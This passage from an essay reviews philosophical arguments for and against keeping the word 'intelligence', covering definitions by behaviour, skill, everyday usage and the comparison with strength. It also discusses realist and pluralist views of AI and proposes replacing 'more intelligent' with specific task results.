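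A word can also be useful without naming a natural kind. Serpico admits that natural kinds are usually categories, and that it is unclear how a quantity could be one. Height is a quantity that depends on many genes, diet and illness, but doctors have no reason to stop measuring it. Serpico also quotes van der Maas and colleagues, who say that there are no genes "for health" and that health has no specific location in the body. Geneticists therefore have good reason to look for the causes of something more specific, but nobody has to stop talking about health. In the same way, a school can use IQ scores to predict which pupils will need help, whatever the scores turn out to consist of.

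### Defining intelligence by behaviour

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo admits to feeling eliminativism's "allure", because researchers have studied intelligence for a century and still disagree about what it is. But he defends the notion of intelligence. He wants a definition that doesn't favour one species, one type of mechanism, or living things over machines. It should stay close to how scientists already use the word and pick out something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't.

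He proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. General behaviour suits many circumstances, flexible behaviour changes when the circumstances do, and adaptive behaviour changes in response to experience. The definition doesn't require intelligence to be a natural kind, so it is compatible with the parts claim.

A program that can only recognise objects in pictures fails this test because its behaviour isn't general. Deep Blue fails too, although Coelho Mollo is willing to call its choice of chess moves rational. Bacteria may have cognition in a broad sense, but they count as intelligent only if they meet the higher standard. His definition is therefore more useful than Levin and Yuste's, which applies even to motor proteins.

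The philosopher Ned Block raised an old objection to definitions of this sort. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible response to every possible input and looks up the right one. It would behave intelligently, but Block thought it clearly wouldn't be intelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working definition only has to suit systems that could really exist.

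Language models pose a more practical difficulty. Their behaviour can be general and flexible, but most deployed models learn little that lasts beyond a conversation. Whether they are adaptive "often enough" is a matter of judgement, and describing the four features separately would be more informative. The definition gives biologists and AI researchers a shared subject, but it can't support most comparisons because it includes no rule for ranking a more flexible system against a more adaptive one.

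Carlotta Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, uses almost the same features to conclude that every skilled behaviour is intelligent, whether the skill is proving theorems or making pots. She calls this view "socialism" and contrasts it with "elitism", which reserves intelligence, or the highest degree of it, for intellectual skills. Skilled potters are more likely than less skilled ones to succeed with new shapes and techniques. In a study from the 1950s, workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years were still getting faster. Instincts, such as the wild song of zebra finches, which never changes, don't qualify as skills.

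An elitist might reply that physical skills need little knowledge. The classic evidence is the patient H.M., who could no longer form memories of facts or events after brain surgery but still learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Pavese points out that H.M. had to be reminded of basic facts about the task every time, so knowledge mattered as well as practice. She adds that intellectual work is less conscious than it seems, since mathematicians often find the answer to a problem after setting it aside.

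Pavese argues that because skilled behaviours are alike, they probably have similar causes. This is her weakest step, because a schoolchild and a language model use different methods to work out that 36 plus 59 is 95. The inference is safer when all the skills are human, although some brain injuries impair one ability and spare another. Unlike Serpico, Pavese treats intelligence as a natural kind, but the evidence for shared machinery in the brain doesn't show that it is one.

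Pavese is more convincing about the word's social effects. People readily infer that a maths genius is a genius, but not that a soccer genius is one. She argues that if such rankings are arbitrary, they are likely to be unfair to people with practical skills. She would solve this by using the word more widely. Dropping the word would also end this ranking, though the prestige might move to whatever word replaced it.

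### What people mean by "smart"

In *Street Smarts*, Devin Curry (2021) argues that when people call someone smart, they mean that the person is better than others at solving intellectual problems the speaker considers worth solving. On this account, the everyday word has never expressed a theory about the brain. Two speakers who value different problems can disagree about who is smart without either being wrong.

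Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 percent of children had parasitic illnesses. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children knew and could use herbal remedies. The results were unrelated to the children's scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and children who knew more about remedies tended to know less English vocabulary. Many families placed little value on formal schooling, and some people refused to take studious children as apprentices. An American teacher might therefore call a child unintelligent while her uncle calls her clever. Curry thinks both can be right, because each judges a real ability by a different standard.

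Desmond and Haslam also hold that intelligence lies in the eye of the beholder. On Curry's account, the beholder chooses which problems matter, but whether the child can solve them is a matter of fact, so some opinions about the child's intelligence are better than others.

This is a good defence of the word in ordinary life, where people usually share enough background to know which problems the speaker has in mind. It is less helpful in forecasts about AI. Whether a machine can design a better chip doesn't depend on what anyone values, so a forecaster should name the task. Curry also observes that the word is almost absent from cognitive psychology and neuroscience, apart from research on individual differences. Scientists who study how particular mental processes work already do largely without it, which is the best evidence that such fields would lose little by accepting the word claim.

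### A word like "strength"

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on the bitter lesson defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it to "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift heavier weights, grip harder and beat her at wrestling, among many other things. It doesn't require believing in an essence of strength. The word is a useful shorthand because these abilities usually go together.

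The comparison with strength also shows how the word "intelligence" could fail. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, the word "strength" would be worthless and people should abandon it. But it would also be a mistake to insist that Tyson was objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might be the better boxer and the other the better weightlifter. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there is no clear answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

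Alexander notes that scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at a similar 0.76. The SAT correlation is more striking, because reading and maths are different tasks, while squeezing with either hand is nearly the same task. But schools teach both reading and maths, which raises the SAT correlation.

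Suppose we pick two students at random, and one is better at maths. With a correlation of this size, and if scores follow the usual bell curves, there is roughly a 76 percent chance that the same student also has the higher verbal score. The chance would be 50 percent with no correlation, and only about 56 percent with 0.185, the average correlation between tasks in other animals. The label "more intelligent" is therefore a fairly good basis for guessing which of two people will do better on a test they haven't taken, but a poor basis for similar guesses about other animals, such as mice.

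AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate at about 0.7, so the word should work about as well for comparing one model with another. It works much less well for comparing models with people, because a strange intelligence can be far better than a person at one task and far worse at another. Alexander's own test therefore supports keeping the word for some comparisons and dropping it for others.

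Alexander also uses strength to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. In his example, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it could take the steroids and become stronger still. The example works even if strength has no essence, so denying that intelligence has an essence is not enough to rule out an explosion. He acknowledges that the example doesn't show that one will happen.

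### Realists and pluralists

In AI research, the choice of words might have practical consequences. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists, who believe in one universal kind of intelligence, and pluralists, who believe in many kinds that can't be compared, interpret the same evidence differently and recommend different policies.

| Question | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Why do larger models do better on many tests? | They are approaching a universal method | Developers have optimised them for those tests |
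| How should researchers test AI? | Combine results from many subjects | Test each ability separately |
| Why do models fail at some tasks? | They need more training or a missing part | They work in a fundamentally different way from people |
| Which risks matter most? | Superintelligence that people can't control | Present harms, such as bias and misinformation |
| What should governments regulate? | How capable a system is | How people use it |

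To illustrate the first disagreement, Oldenburg and colleagues contrast two papers. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early form of artificial general intelligence. In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. But the two papers are based on different results, because Mitchell wrote two years before the release of GPT-4, which was much more capable than the systems she had seen.

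A better example is the sudden appearance of new abilities as models grow. Realists may see a real leap in reasoning, while pluralists may suspect that the leap comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get the answer right only 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, that rises to 35 percent, and at 99 percent, to 90 percent. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a leap on the test. A realist could accept this explanation and remain a realist, because it doesn't depend on how many kinds of intelligence there are.

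The two views needn't lead to different tests either. A research group can publish a separate score for each subject along with an average, and many already do. The separate scores show where a system is weak. The average helps predict how it will do on a test it hasn't taken, so pluralists have a reason to calculate it too.

Pluralists have a stronger case when they compare very different creatures. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the direction and distance they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work very badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks are more useful. It makes little sense to ask whether an ant or a forest bird is the better navigator overall. But we can ask which of them would get home from a particular place, so pluralists go too far if they reject all comparisons between different kinds of mind.

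Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism may leave the word "intelligence" too broad to be useful, so a consistent pluralist should accept the word claim. They also recognise that if no human measure applies to a machine, people can't easily tell whether it will become dangerous. Measures of particular abilities avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a test of whether a program can break into a bank's computers is meaningful even if the program's mind is nothing like a human's.

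### Do views about risk follow?

The link between these conceptions and views about risk is weaker than the table suggests. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realism leads people to expect that advanced systems will develop coherent goals and become difficult to control. But a universal method for solving problems needn't come with any particular goals, so this fear requires a separate argument about what goals AI systems will have. A realist who thought the universal method was a century away might also worry more about biased software today.

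Pluralists have no reason to dismiss catastrophic risks. A program superhuman at designing viruses but useless at everything else could still help someone start a pandemic. A collection of specialised systems could together run companies or armies beyond anyone's control, even if nobody could say how intelligent the collection was. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves note that many researchers take both superintelligence and present harms seriously.

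Their examples from safety research have the same weakness, because what people build is poor evidence of what they believe about intelligence. They describe Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, as a realist method because it assumes a single set of values that training can shape. But a developer who believed a model was a bundle of separate skills might still train it this way, because the method is cheap and seems to work.

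Legislators can regulate both the uses and the capabilities of AI systems without deciding what intelligence is, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Oldenburg and colleagues present the Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts systems by how people use them. But the final law, adopted in 2024, also has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

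### Rewriting one sentence

The most literal eliminativist translation of "This model is more intelligent than that one" would be "This model has more or better tools than that one." This translation is worse than the original because nobody has a list of the tools inside either model or a way to count them. Machery could replace "concept" with the names of its varieties, but eliminativists about intelligence can't yet do the same.

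Instead of using the word "intelligence", researchers can name the tasks. Suppose they give two models the same software, an hour and $10 for each task. Model A solves 80 percent of a set of maths problems, repairs 60 percent of a set of faulty programs and produces usable charts 40 percent of the time. Model B's scores are 65, 50 and 45 percent. The researchers could then write, "With the same software, time and money, Model A solved more of these maths problems and repaired more of these programs than Model B, but designed fewer usable charts."

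Other researchers can now check the claim. The sentence includes the exception about charts, which would matter to a newspaper choosing between the models. It also gives the budget, because a model that does worse with $10 might do better with $1,000. And it is hard to mistake for a claim that Model A would be better at running a company or winning a war.

Replacing "more intelligent" with a list of results takes more words and also leaves out a prediction. "More intelligent" implies that Model A will probably also do better on tasks nobody has tested, which is often what people most want to know. Eliminativists can restore this prediction by adding a second sentence: "Models that do better on these tests usually do better on others too." This keeps the useful part of the old word as a claim that evidence could refute. The claim may be false for a new kind of model, or for a task very unlike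 the tests.

For most conversations, this is too much trouble. People usually understand well enough when a teacher says that one pupil is brighter than another, or a programmer says that this year's model is smarter than last year's. The longer version is worth the effort when a lot depends on the difference between thinking well and getting things done. For example, Gloor's claim that AI may soon surpass the human level splits into the claim that AI may soon out-think any individual person and the claim that it may soon achieve more than humanity can with all its machines and institutions. A forecaster who infers the second from the first then has to explain how the programs would get the factories, energy and cooperation they would need.
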